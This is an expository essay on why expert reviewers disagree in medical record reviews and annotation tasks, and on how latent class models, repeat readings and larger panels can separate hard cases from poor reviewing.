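False alarms can easily outnumber real failures when failures are rare, which makes the fall from 9% of ratings to under 1% of deaths less surprising. Suppose 24 of 1,000 deaths are preventable, meaning that a very large panel would judge them so. Three reviewers read every record. Each recognises a preventable death half of the time and wrongly calls 10% of the other deaths preventable, and their errors are independent.

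| Votes for "preventable" | Preventable deaths | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 26 |
| 1 | 9 | 237 |
| 0 | 3 | 712 |

A single reviewer would report about 110 preventable deaths. Majority rule would reduce this to 39, which is still over 60% too many. Only 9 of the 246 deaths with one vote for preventability are preventable, and most deaths with two votes out of three are not preventable either.

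Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007), in *Overestimating Outcome Rates*, ran simulations based on the published studies of preventable deaths. Majority rule with three reviewers inflated the count by 50% to 100% compared with a reliable measurement, such as 50 reviewers per case. They expect the same inflation wherever the true rate is below about 20% and reviews have low to moderate reliability. Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania (2007), in *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty*, also concluded that a single reviewer tends to overestimate errors.

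An organiser can reduce false alarms by requiring reviewers to be more confident or more of them to agree. Thomas and colleagues examined the effect in 2002, using hospital records from Utah and Colorado. Three physicians had independently reviewed 500 of the records, with a kappa of only about 0.2 on preventability. In *Preventable Deaths at Acute Care Hospitals*, a thesis reviewing this literature, Kobewka (2016) reports that the rate of preventable adverse events ranged from 0.8% to 32.3% of admissions, depending on how confident the reviewers had to be and how many had to agree.

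That is a fortyfold range from the same kind of record. Because both requirements varied, the range does not show how much the low-confidence verdicts contributed by themselves. The English deaths give a rough idea, since dropping every grade 4 would remove 60% of the preventable deaths. Neither calculation shows that the excluded verdicts were wrong. A reviewer who writes "more than 50/50, but close call" may have judged a borderline case correctly and reported honestly how close it was. If the organiser discards all such verdicts, the remaining reviews will look more reliable partly because the hard cases are gone.

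### What repeated reviews did to "preventable" verdicts

Hayward and Hofer's *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), the first analysis of the American data described above, had already found signs of this inflation in real reviews. Reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. According to Kobewka, the 6% fell to 1.3% once Hayward and Hofer allowed for disagreement between reviewers and for the few extreme ratings. It fell again, to 0.5%, when they counted only patients who would have lived at least three months in good health.

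Individual verdicts are more informative than the totals. California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors* reports that in almost every case where one reviewer attributed the death to an error, most of the other reviewers disagreed. One reviewer's slip on a clear case would produce this pattern, but so would a moderately close case that one in six physicians would call preventable, because those physicians would be outvoted on most panels.

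Hayward favoured the second explanation. He told Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001) that the supposed errors were mostly difficult decisions about very sick patients rather than outright blunders. Many, he said, were differences of opinion that most people would not call errors. He had studied the reviews closely, but this was an interview remark, and he gave no count to support it.

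Lucian Leape disagreed with almost everything else in the study. He had been an investigator on the Harvard Medical Practice Study, a review of New York hospital records that was one source for the Institute of Medicine's 1999 estimate of 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year from medical error. In his reply, *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (Leape, 2001), he pointed out that only 62 of the 111 deaths had more than one review and only 29 had more than two. The 6% amounted to seven patients. Two statisticians he consulted objected to the method of adjustment. He added that 6% was close to the 8% the Harvard study had found before any adjustment.

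He also argued that Hayward and Hofer's reviewers may have been biased. The Harvard reviewers had no idea what they would find, he said, so they had no reason to lean either way. By the time of the newer study, most physicians had heard the alarming figures and did not want to believe them, so its reviewers may have wished, perhaps unconsciously, to show that things were not so bad.

The dates weaken this argument but don't refute it. The physicians did their reviews in the late 1990s, and Hayward said the study began long before the Institute of Medicine's report, so the uproar over that report cannot have influenced the study's design. But the Harvard results had been in print since 1991. Leape offers no direct evidence about the reviewers' attitudes, and such evidence would be hard to obtain.

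If he was right, the reviewers shared a bias, which comparing their ratings with each other cannot reveal. Correcting for noise would not remove it either, because the correction moves the estimate towards the reviewers' average, and the average is what the bias has shifted. Knowing that the patient died could bias the same reviewers in the opposite direction. The later analysis of British deaths, with different reviewers and a different statistical model, also left almost no death above 50%, which answers Leape's complaint about the sample better than his complaint about bias. (Hofer was an author of both studies.)

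### A group of deaths that drew every rating

The American sample deliberately included extra deaths with signs of possible harm, and few of the deaths had many reviews. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) avoided both problems. It covered all 480 deaths over about three months at one Canadian hospital, and four physicians, drawn at random from a pool of 13, rated each death from 0 to 100.

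The reviewers read summaries instead of the hospital records. For each case, a nurse and a physician had each read the record, and a third clinician had combined their notes into a summary that listed anything in the care that could have been better. This should have removed one common cause of disagreement, since no reviewer had to find the important page. Yet the ICC for a single reviewer was only 0.14, lower than in the British or American reviews. This is partly because the cases varied little, with about 80% of the ratings exactly zero.

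The paper also gives an ICC of 0.68 for the average of four reviewers, which is inconsistent with an ICC of 0.14 for a single reviewer. Under the standard formula, the average of four such reviewers would have an ICC of 0.56 / 1.42, or about 0.39. The average of all 13 reviewers in the pool would have an ICC of 0.68, so the paper may give the wrong number of reviewers for that figure. Anyone who used the 0.68 to plan a panel of four would greatly overestimate the panel's reliability.

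Kobewka and colleagues then fitted a latent class model, which infers hidden groups of cases from the ratings alone. It divided the deaths into two groups, which the researchers labelled after seeing how reviewers had rated them.

| Rating by one reviewer | "Possibly preventable" (8.4% of deaths) | "Nonpreventable" (91.6% of deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 50% | 97% |
| 26–50 | 25% | 2% |
| Above 50 | 25% | 0.6% |

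The researchers had expected the deaths to fall into a preventable group and a nonpreventable one, but half of the ratings in the more preventable group were in the lowest band. A reviewer had only a one-in-four chance of rating a death in that group above 50%, so the researchers could not say which of these deaths, if any, better care would have prevented.

If the four reviewers rated independently, about 27 of the 480 deaths would have exactly one rating above 50, about 17 of them in the possibly preventable group and 10 in the nonpreventable group. Such a lone vote would more often be a warning worth following up than a false alarm, unlike in the invented example, where reviewers wrongly flagged 10% of sound cases instead of 0.6%. The meaning of a lone vote therefore depends on how rarely reviewers raise false alarms as well as on how rare bad cases are. If two reviewers rated a death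 above 50, it would almost certainly belong to the possibly preventable group.

However, the independence assumption hides a large difference in severity. In his thesis on the same data, Kobewka reports that one reviewer rated 29 of 120 deaths (24%) above 50%, meaning more likely preventable than not. The other reviewers did so in about 1.2% of their reviews. This one physician did 6% of the 1,920 reviews but gave 57% of the 51 ratings above 50%. Chance in the allocation of cases can't explain a twentyfold difference, because Kobewka distributed them at random.

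The latent class model assumed that every reviewer had the same error rates, so it treated the severe reviewer's high ratings as information about the deaths. Some deaths may have looked possibly preventable largely because this reviewer read them. Kobewka considered this reviewer's ratings anomalous enough to rerun his models without them. But we cannot tell from the ratings whether this reviewer was wrong, because twelve lenient colleagues and one physician with high standards would produce the same numbers.

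### Does disagreement gather near the threshold?

The hospital studies support part of the claim. Reviewers agreed very well on clear cases at the lower end of the scale. In the Canadian study, they rated deaths in the nonpreventable group 25 or less 97% of the time, and most of the disagreement concerned a small minority of deaths. In the English study, reviewers themselves considered most of their "preventable" verdicts close calls. Hayward's description of hard decisions about very sick patients is also what one would expect if the disputed deaths were difficult to judge.

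Some of the apparent clustering, though, is arithmetic. When reviewers split over a death, its average rating lands in the middle whatever the reason for the split. Ratings of 5 and 95 average 50, and so do ratings of 48 and 52. Middling averages in disputed cases therefore don't show whether any individual reviewer found them close. Ratings can also vary less when their average is near either end of the scale. If a death has an average rating of 5 out of 100, the standard deviation of its ratings cannot exceed about 22 points, but at an average of 50 it can reach 50. The two middle grades of the six-point scale are also labelled "close call", so when reviewers one grade apart give opposite verdicts, both have by definition reported a close call.

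The studies also cover only one side of the threshold well. The model predicts that disagreement rises as cases approach the threshold and falls again well beyond it, where the care was so bad that every reviewer can see it. Almost no deaths lay that far beyond the threshold. The English reviewers rated 4 deaths in 3,400 as definitely avoidable, and the Canadian analysis found no group that reviewers consistently rated high. With so few clear failures, the data cannot show whether disagreement peaks at 50% or keeps growing as suspicion of poor care increases. Studies that select cases with known serious errors could distinguish the two.

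If reviewers had regarded the possibly preventable deaths in Canada as close to 50-50, most of their ratings should have been between about 25 and 75. Only 37% were, while half were lower and 13% were higher. The group may have mixed deaths of different kinds, some at 10% and some at 90%, which would widen the spread. But the physicians still seem to have disagreed about whether better care would have made any real difference, which is a larger disagreement than whether the chance was 45% or 55%.

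Differences in severity between reviewers also cause disagreement, largely regardless of how close a case is to the official threshold. A severe reviewer's own threshold may lie at what colleagues would call 20%, where there are far more deaths than at 50%. Severity can therefore account for only 7% to 17% of the variation in ratings and still decide most of the rare verdicts, as it did in Canada. The proportion of English deaths above the threshold fell between two rounds of review, from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012/13, although the proportion with any sign of avoidability hardly changed (11.3% and 9.4%). Hogan and colleagues list better care among the possible reasons, along with sicker patients, a reworded question and a growing reluctance to criticise other clinicians. The last two would mean that the reviewers' standard had changed while the deaths had not.

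Manaseki-Holland and colleagues concluded in 2016 that hospitals should stop asking whether a death was preventable and ask how good the care was. That question is more relevant to reviewing decision quality, and reviewers can answer it without guessing what would have happened with different care. But clinicians who rated the overall quality of care in the same case notes still disagreed, and Te (2022), who studied them, described the sources of their disagreement as unknown.

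## Can the ratings alone tell the two apart?

Few of the hospital studies recorded why their reviewers disagreed, but the ratings may help show why. A careless reviewer should disagree with colleagues on many cases, and an ambiguous case should divide many reviewers. Statisticians have built models that use these patterns to estimate each reviewer's accuracy. Each model relies on an assumption about what the true answers are like, which strongly affects whether the model attributes a disagreement to reviewer error or to an ambiguous case.

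### How a latent class model works

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates when the true answers are unknown. It uses a latent class model, like the one Kobewka and colleagues fitted to the Canadian deaths. The model assumes that every case belongs to one of a few hidden classes. If reviewers answer yes or no, there are two classes, for instance "adverse event" and "no adverse event". Each reviewer has a sensitivity, the chance of a yes when the case is an adverse event, and a specificity, the chance of a no when it is not. The prevalence is the share of cases that are adverse events.

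The model also assumes that reviewers err independently given a case's class. Under this assumption, if one physician misses an adverse event, the next is no more likely to miss it than if the first had caught it.

If the reviewers' error rates were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability that a particular case is an adverse event. The odds start at prevalence / (1 − prevalence). Each yes vote multiplies them by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and each no vote multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, using that reviewer's error rates.

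Since nobody knows the error rates, the method alternates between guessing the classes and guessing the rates. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give an example in which three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The estimation starts from the majority opinion. At least two radiologists saw thickening in 76 men. Radiologist 2 missed 19 of the 76, a miss rate of 25%, and saw thickening in 59 of the other 1,616, a false alarm rate of 3.7%. The method then uses all three radiologists' rates in Bayes' rule to give each man a probability of having the condition. It recalculates the rates, counting a man whose probability is 30% as three-tenths of a case, and repeats the cycle until the numbers stop changing, which took three rounds in this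 example.

In the final estimates, radiologist 2 missed 36% of cases and the others about 25%, and his false alarm rate was about three times theirs. Putting these estimates into Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities:

| Who saw thickening | Men | Probability that it was there |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 34 | Almost 100% |
| 1 and 3 | 19 | 99% |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 95% |
| 2 and 3 | 11 | 95% |
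| Only 1 | 23 | 27% |
| Only 3 | 21 | 27% |
| Only 2 | 59 | 6% |
| None | 1,513 | 0.1% |

Majority voting would treat the three kinds of lone vote alike. The model gives a lone vote from radiologist 2 much less weight, because he so often sees thickening when the others do not.

Walter and Irwig cautioned that radiologist 2 might be less accurate, or might be applying a different definition of an abnormal X-ray. Or radiologists 1 and 3 might tend to make the same mistakes, which would make him look worse than he is. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Three reviewers produce eight possible patterns of votes and therefore only seven independent counts, and the model has seven unknowns (two error rates for each reviewer, plus the prevalence). Estimating the unknowns uses all seven counts, leaving none to check the model's assumptions. Four reviewers produce 15 independent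 counts for nine unknowns, which leaves six for checking.

### Thirty physicians and 319 cases

Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, applied the model to an unusually large panel. Thirty American and Canadian physicians each read the same 319 case reports about patients who had developed new or worse problems after leaving hospital. They used the usual six-point scale to rate the evidence that medical care had caused the problem, and the researchers counted a rating of 4 or more as a vote for an adverse event.

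The strictest physician called 7% of the cases adverse events and the most lenient called 68%. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26. Forster and colleagues were most struck by how widely the ratings varied, and they pointed out that no case received all 30 votes. But a unanimous case would have needed a yes from the strictest physician, who said yes to only 22 of the 319 cases. Country, experience, previous involvement in lawsuits and opinions about patient safety did not predict how strictly a physician rated.

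The latent class model's estimates of sensitivity ranged from 0.06 to 0.93 and of specificity from 0.50 to 0.98. Together, a physician's two estimates can indicate skill as well as severity. One physician recognised 27% of the adverse events and correctly cleared 98% of the other cases, while another recognised 91% and cleared 51%. Under the threshold model, their impressions separated the two classes about equally well, by 1.5 and 1.4 standard deviations, so these two mainly had different standards. A third physician recognised 71% and cleared 50%, a separation of only about 0.5, which suggests poor judgment whatever the standard. But the latent class model describes all three by their error rates, so a strict standard appears in it as a tendency to miss adverse events.

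To calculate how likely a case was to be an adverse event, Forster and colleagues gave every physician the same sensitivity, 0.64, and specificity, 0.83. Consider a case with 14 votes out of 30. With a prevalence of 0.476 (the figure in the paper's abstract; the main text has 0.464), the calculation runs as follows:

- If the case is an adverse event, the chance of these particular 14 yeses and 16 noes is 0.64¹⁴ × 0.36¹⁶, or about 1.5 in 10 billion.
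- If it is not, the chance is 0.17¹⁴ × 0.83¹⁶, or about 0.0085 in 10 billion.
- The first chance is about 180 times the second. Multiplying by the starting odds of 0.476 / 0.524 gives odds of about 164 to 1, a probability of 0.99.

The published table also gives 0.99, so under the model the case was almost certainly an adverse event, although 16 of the 30 physicians declined to call it one. The physicians miss over a third of adverse events, so a real one gets about 19 votes on average. Any other case gets about five, and this case's 14 votes are closer to 19. One or two votes can change the verdict, since the published probability is 16% for a case with 11 votes, 62% with 12 and 93% with 13.

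### A class for the borderline cases

The calculation compares only two explanations. If there were also a class of borderline cases, on which each physician had a 0.45 chance of saying yes, there would be a 14% chance that a borderline case received exactly 14 yeses and 16 noes. The chance would be 2.2% for an adverse event and about 0.01% for any other case. If only one case in ten were borderline, a case with 14 yeses would have a 60% chance of being borderline and a 40% chance of being an adverse event.

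The factor of six does not prove that borderline cases exist, because a class invented to match one split will match it well. The vote totals in the study are better evidence. The model classified about 46% of the 319 cases, or 148, as adverse events, but a majority of physicians judged only 111 to be adverse events. That leaves about 37 without a majority, when a sensitivity of 0.64 and independent errors should have produced about 12. Seven cases received no votes at all, though the model predicts fewer than one. Differences in physicians' severity don't explain these excesses, because all 30 read every case, and a fixed mixture of strict and lenient reviewers makes the totals within a class vary slightly less than if all were equally strict. The cases within each class must have differed from one another, or groups of physicians must have reacted alike to certain kinds of case.

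Close cases break the independence assumption even if every reviewer works alone. Suppose 80% of adverse events are clear, and each reviewer recognises 98% of those. The other 20% lie on the threshold, where each verdict is a coin toss. The reviewers' average sensitivity is then 88%. If they erred independently, two reviewers would both miss 1.3% of adverse events, but they both miss 5% because their misses fall mostly on the same close cases. When one reviewer misses an adverse event, the case is more likely to be close, so the next reviewer is more likely to miss it too.

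A model with two classes cannot mark a case as close, so it puts each close case in one class and counts every vote for the other class as a mistake. The case with 14 votes adds a miss to the records of the 16 physicians who did not vote for an adverse event. A case with ten votes, which has a 2% probability of being an adverse event, adds a false alarm to the records of the ten physicians who voted for one. These physicians may not have overlooked anything.

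Shared errors have the opposite effect. When most reviewers make the same error on a case, the model puts the case in the wrong class, counts their judgments as correct, and counts the few correct judgments as errors. Walter and Irwig warned that reviewers with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients, and that the estimated error rates will then be too low.

The usual checks for shared blind spots are unreliable. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated the results of four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Across 504 combinations of settings, the checks singled out the right pair only 10% to 12% of the time and flagged the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time. They detected a problem with the model as a whole in 65% to 74% of the simulations.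 An organiser who used these checks to find out which two clinicians share a blind spot would usually identify the wrong pair.

In latent class analysis generally, the analyst can choose the number of classes and so can add a borderline class. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) explain in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the Dawid–Skene model must have as many classes as there are answers available to reviewers, because otherwise its estimates could not be interpreted as the accuracy of those answers. A reviewer who can only answer yes or no cannot be right about a case in the borderline class. Reviewers could be allowed to answer "borderline", though they may then disagree about which cases are borderline.

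### Giving each case its own difficulty

Other models let difficulty vary continuously from case to case. The idea comes from the item response models used to score examinations, which give every candidate an ability and every question a difficulty. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), which is 50% when the two are equal. Examiners know the correct answers. In 2009 Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed a model for people labelling images in which the correct answers are unknown too:

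chance of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill × clarity))

| | Clear case (clarity 2) | Obscure case (clarity 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| **Skilled reviewer (skill 2)** | 98% | 62% |
| **Weak reviewer (skill 0.5)** | 73% | 53% |

Clarity is always positive, and as it approaches zero even the best reviewer can only guess. Skill can be negative, as when a reviewer has misunderstood the instructions and reliably gives the wrong answer. As before, the procedure alternates between estimating the probable labels and estimating the skills and clarities. A dissent on an obscure case now lowers a reviewer's estimated skill only slightly, because the case's low clarity accounts for much of the disagreement.

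Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 labellers judging 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Majority voting gave the wrong label for 11.2% of images, the Dawid–Skene model for 8.4% and their new model for 4.5%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but majority voting could do this badly only if the ratio was reversed, with about 48 poor labellers and two good ones. The simulation therefore shows how the model performs when there are a few experts among many poor labellers, which is unlike a panel of clinicians. In a test with real people, who judged whether 160 photographed smiles were genuine, the model agreed with two certified experts on 78% of the images, while majority voting agreed with them on 72%. The researchers note that even certified experts find this task hard, so some of the remaining disagreements may be due to the experts' own errors.

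Such models need a lot of data. The smile study collected about 22 labels for each image. In other simulations, 4 to 20 labellers each judged 2,000 images, and the estimates of skill and clarity came closer to the true values as the number of labellers grew. A review with three clinicians per case provides very little data, since the only possible results are unanimity and a two-to-one split, and a single split is weak evidence about that case. Much of the estimated clarity will then come from the analyst's starting assumptions.

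Those assumptions also fix the scale. Doubling every skill and halving every clarity leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as with the ratio d/s earlier, so we cannot tell from the votes whether the whole panel is unskilled or all the cases are obscure. Whitehill and colleagues therefore assume a typical skill and a typical clarity in advance. Their model can rank reviewers against each other and cases against each other, but it cannot determine how much of the overall disagreement comes from the reviewers and how much from the cases.

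Medical statisticians have tried other ways to relax the independence assumption and met similar difficulties. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, added a term for dependence between tests, but the model then had more unknowns than the data could fix, so there was no unique answer. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated results with realistic patterns of dependence. Models that included the right dependencies did much better than models that assumed independence, but when the researchers left the model to work out a complicated pattern, the estimation often failed to settle on an answer. An organiser who already knows which reviewers think alike can correct for it, but identifying those reviewers from the votes is much harder.

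### What one reading by each reviewer leaves open

The simplest reviews have two reviewers who read each case once. Suppose two clinicians judge 100 pieces of AI advice. They both accept 41, both reject 41 and split over 18, with each of them the stricter one nine times. Their kappa is 0.64. At least three accounts fit these figures exactly:

- Every case is clear, half of the advice is acceptable, and each clinician gets one verdict in ten wrong through carelessness. They then both accept 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 41% of the advice.
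- The clinicians never err on a clear case, but 36 of the 100 lie exactly on the threshold, where their verdicts are coin tosses. They both accept 32 clear cases and a quarter of the 36, again 41.
- The standard settles 82 cases and says nothing about the other 18, on which the clinicians hold firm and opposite opinions.

The organiser should retrain the clinicians if the first account is right, leave them alone if the second is, and rewrite the standard if the third is. The table of ratings cannot show which account is right. Walter and Irwig count three independent numbers from two reviewers, but five unknowns in even the plain two-class model, which leaves out case difficulty.

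A third clinician would not help to choose between carelessness and coin tosses in this example, since on either account the three would be unanimous on 73 cases and split over 27. A fourth would help. Out of 1,000 cases, the expected results are:

| Votes of four clinicians | Carelessness on all cases alike | 36% of cases on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 656 | 685 |
| 3–1 | 295 | 180 |
| 2–2 | 49 | 135 |

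Careless slips are scattered across cases, so they mostly produce lone dissenters, while hard cases more often split the panel evenly. If several reviewers judge every case and there are enough cases, the vote totals show whether disagreement concentrates on particular cases, which is the most the ratings alone can show. The surplus of evenly split cases in Forster's study is a sign of such concentration.

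Adding more clinicians does not separate threshold cases from cases that the standard leaves open. If half of all clinicians would firmly accept a piece of advice and half would firmly reject it, a panel drawn at random will split exactly as if each member had tossed a coin. Asking the same clinicians again would show the difference, because those with firm opinions would give the same answers. Patterns across cases can also give a hint. If the same two clinicians always side together against the same two colleagues when a patient refuses to go to hospital, they probably hold a view about refusals. But finding such a pattern takes many refusals and reviewers who judge most of them.

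Variance models, which divided the ratings of hospital deaths into case, reviewer and residue, run into the same obstacle. They treat a rating as a sum:

rating = average + case + reviewer + (reviewer's response to this case) + (that day's variation)

The case term can be estimated because several reviewers rate each case, and the reviewer term because each reviewer rates several cases. The last two terms, pattern noise and occasion noise, can't be separated when each reviewer rates a case only once, as in the reviews of deaths and HealthBench, because a single rating shows only their sum. Suppose that sum has a variance of 9. A panel with a pattern variance of 8 and an occasion variance of 1 would produce ratings with the same residual variance as a panel with the values reversed. A larger sample would estimate the 9 more precisely but wouldn't show how it divides.

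Even when a reviewer has read the same cases repeatedly, the model may fail to use the extra information. In Dawid and Skene's original example, anaesthetists used a four-point scale to rate 45 patients' health before surgery. One of them assessed every patient's form three times, several weeks apart. The standard model treats the errors in his three readings as independent, so if he had a settled but idiosyncratic view of a patient, the model counted it as three separate votes. Pullin and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, did not model the passage of time either.

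Some apparent disagreement comes from missing labels rather than from the cases themselves. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, studied three annotators who labelled the emotions in 1,677 passages of a Hemingway novel. One annotator entered an emotion for only 184 passages, while the other two did so for 1,593 and 1,369, so many apparent disagreements were blanks. The researchers call the patterns they found signatures of disagreement rather than causes, because their data cannot show why any particular disagreement arose.

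### One right answer or several?

All the models that estimate accuracy in this way assume that every case has one correct answer, which the reviewers perceive imperfectly. For many questions this is right. The lining of a man's lungs either was thickened or was not, and treating the radiologists as imperfect instruments gives a better estimate than taking a majority vote. The assumption is also practical, because someone has to decide whether the advice passes, and votes weighted by demonstrated skill are a better basis for that decision than a majority that includes careless reviewers. Even in the model that assigns each image a clarity, an image of zero clarity still has a correct label, though reviewers can find it only by luck.

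Other researchers doubt that a correct answer always exists. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) cites Aroyo and Welty (2015) and Plank, among others, for the view that disagreement often reflects several defensible readings, especially on subjective questions. On that view, keeping only the consensus discards information. The man who will not leave his disabled wife is an example. If most of a panel believes that the system should have insisted on hospital, a latent class model will class his case as unacceptable and lower the estimated accuracy of every reviewer who disagreed. If most of the panel believes the opposite, the model will do the reverse.

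Forster and colleagues state the single-truth position unusually plainly when they write that "agreement defines accuracy". They suggest testing physicians against a training set of cases and taking agreement into account when choosing reviewers. This is sensible if physicians who disagree with their colleagues are poor at recognising adverse events. But if those physicians hold a different, defensible standard, selecting for agreement improves the reliability figures by removing one side of an open question. The kappas between pairs of physicians formed two clusters, around 0.20 and 0.45. The researchers attribute these to one population of reviewers who agree and another who do not, but two populations with different standards might produce a similar pattern.

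Yet Forster and colleagues end the same paper by doubting their own model. They suggest that it may be a mistake to treat adverse events as all or nothing, because medical care can contribute to a bad outcome to varying degrees. Infections are more common after operations on contaminated tissue than after clean ones, so care may have contributed more to an infection that follows a clean operation. If so, physicians who disagree about whether care caused an infection may be giving yes-or-no answers to a question of degree. This differs from Aroyo and Welty's position, since the degree could have a true value even if the yes or no does not.

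The view that a case can have several right answers can be used to excuse any verdict. A clinician who skipped a sentence can defend the verdict as a perspective. But in VariErr NLI, annotators withdrew some of their labels, and by their own account those labels were mistakes. Anyone who holds this view therefore needs some other way to recognise a wrong answer.

Chew and colleagues applied two definitions of error to the same VariErr labels. When they counted a label as wrong if it departed from the consensus, errors varied much more between items (variance 0.55) than between annotators (0.09). When they counted a label as wrong if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, the variance between items was close to zero and the variance between annotators was 1.41. Whether the errors appeared to come from the items or the annotators therefore depended on the definition, although the estimates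 of how much annotators differ are rough because there were only four.

They also found that the odds of departing from the consensus were nine times higher on ambiguous items than on others, but this means little because the researchers had identified the ambiguous items partly from how people labelled them. The odds that annotators would reject their own labels, however, were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Annotators mostly stood by their answers where they disagreed with each other, as one would expect if those items had more than one defensible reading. No model could have extracted this evidence from the original labels, because it came from asking the annotators to look again.

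## Which review designs separate close cases from poor reviewing?

To get evidence that a single round of verdicts does not provide, an organiser can ask reviewers to judge the same cases again, add reviewers, plant cases with known answers, change one detail of a case, or ask reviewers how sure they are. Each method rules out some causes of a split verdict but not others.

### Reading the same case twice

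If a clinician judges a case, forgets it, and then judges it differently, the change must come from her own variation. Repeat reading therefore separates occasion noise from pattern noise, which the variance models could not do. The variance of the difference between a reviewer's two scores for one case is twice her occasion noise. In the earlier example, where the unexplained variance is 9, her two scores will typically differ by about 1.4 points if occasion noise makes up 1 of the 9, and by 4 points if it makes up 8.

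In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a committee at a Dutch university hospital reviewed 50 randomly chosen records from several years earlier a second time, without access to its old findings. Nurses there screen the records of patients who have died for signs of possible harm. A specialist in the relevant field studies each flagged record and presents it to the committee, which decides together. The researchers could compare the committee's two verdicts on preventability for 23 adverse events. For some, the same specialist had presented the record both times, and for others a different one had.

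| Committee's verdicts | Same presenter (12 events) | Different presenter (11 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable both times | 7 | 3 |
| Not preventable both times | 3 | 2 |
| Preventable, then not | 2 | 5 |
| Not preventable, then preventable | 0 | 1 |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.03 |

The paper does not give these counts for the two groups, but they reproduce its totals, kappas and significance tests. It gives the raw agreement with the same presenter as 57%, which must be a mistake, because kappa can never exceed raw agreement. The committee agreed with itself on 10 of the 12 events, or 83%.

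The committee's verdict appeared to follow the presenter, which suggests that each specialist had a fairly stable idea of what counts as preventable and that these ideas differed. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a definition of preventability, which would make many of these cases underdetermined. But the groups are tiny, and a gap this large in the same direction would turn up about 7% of the time even if the presenter made no difference. The presenters also weren't assigned at random, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of death. Seven of the eight changed verdicts went from "preventable" to "not preventable", which suggests that the committee as a whole had become more lenient.

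A breast pathology study with far more data gave different results. Forty-nine pathologists in eight American states each diagnosed the same 60 biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. Atypia means abnormal cells that are not cancer, and carcinoma in situ means cancer cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct.

| Diagnosis | Agreement with own earlier reading | Agreement with other pathologists |
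|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

Pathologists contradicted their own diagnoses of atypia 47% of the time, almost as often as they contradicted each other. If each had applied a firm but different standard, they would have agreed with themselves nearly every time. Slips don't explain much of the self-disagreement, because pathologists changed only 8% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer. If slips were equally common on every kind of slide, they would account for about 8 of the 47 points. Most of the rest probably comes from slides that are hard to classify.

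Part of the gap exists because atypia is in the middle of the scale, where a reading can be wrong in two directions. *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (Elmore, Longton and Carney, 2015) found that 17% of the readings of atypia were too severe and 35% were too mild. Invasive cancer could only be read too mildly, which happened in 4% of readings. The studies of womb-lining biopsies in *Factors associated with interobserver variation amongst pathologists* also found the least agreement in the atypical category.

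A reviewer who contradicts herself isn't necessarily careless. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) followed one expert who repeatedly divided the same myths into segments and labelled the causal role of each. The boundaries stayed in the same places, but the labels changed. A careless reader would probably have changed both, and the paper attributes some of the label changes to passages with more than one legitimate reading. AI models doing the same task did not show this pattern. A model grader that gives the same answer each time may therefore be a poor guide to whether people would find the case clear.

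However, a consistent reviewer can still be wrong. A clinician who doesn't realise why the blood pressure tablet matters will overlook it both times, and one who remembers the case may repeat her old answer.

### Watching agreement over time

Repeat reading assumes that a reviewer's standard stays the same between readings, but it may shift over a long project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) logged the time of every label that three native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, gave to 3,565 tweets. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three annotators also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which suggests that they had stopped considering each tweet.

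Most of the splits, early and late, were between "negative" and "neutral". The researchers regard that boundary as truly ambiguous in Setswana political comment, where criticism is often indirect or ironic. But tweets do not become more ambiguous as a project goes on, and neither their length nor how clearly they were in Setswana had much to do with agreement. If an organiser assigns cases to batches at random, a steady rise in disagreement must come from the reviewers. Someone who looked only at the disputed labels would have attributed the disagreement to the tweets instead.

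Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three annotators labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. The researchers conclude that the time gap is the best predictor of disagreement. Its effect is hard to separate from fatigue, because the early batches had both the shortest gaps and the freshest annotators. Having reviewers judge some of the early cases again at the end would show whether their own verdicts had changed.

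### Adding reviewers

If a share p of all qualified clinicians would accept a piece of advice, the chance that three of them split two to one is 3p(1 − p). That is 75% when clinicians divide evenly and 48% when 80% of them would agree. Ten reviewers distinguish these situations much better than three.
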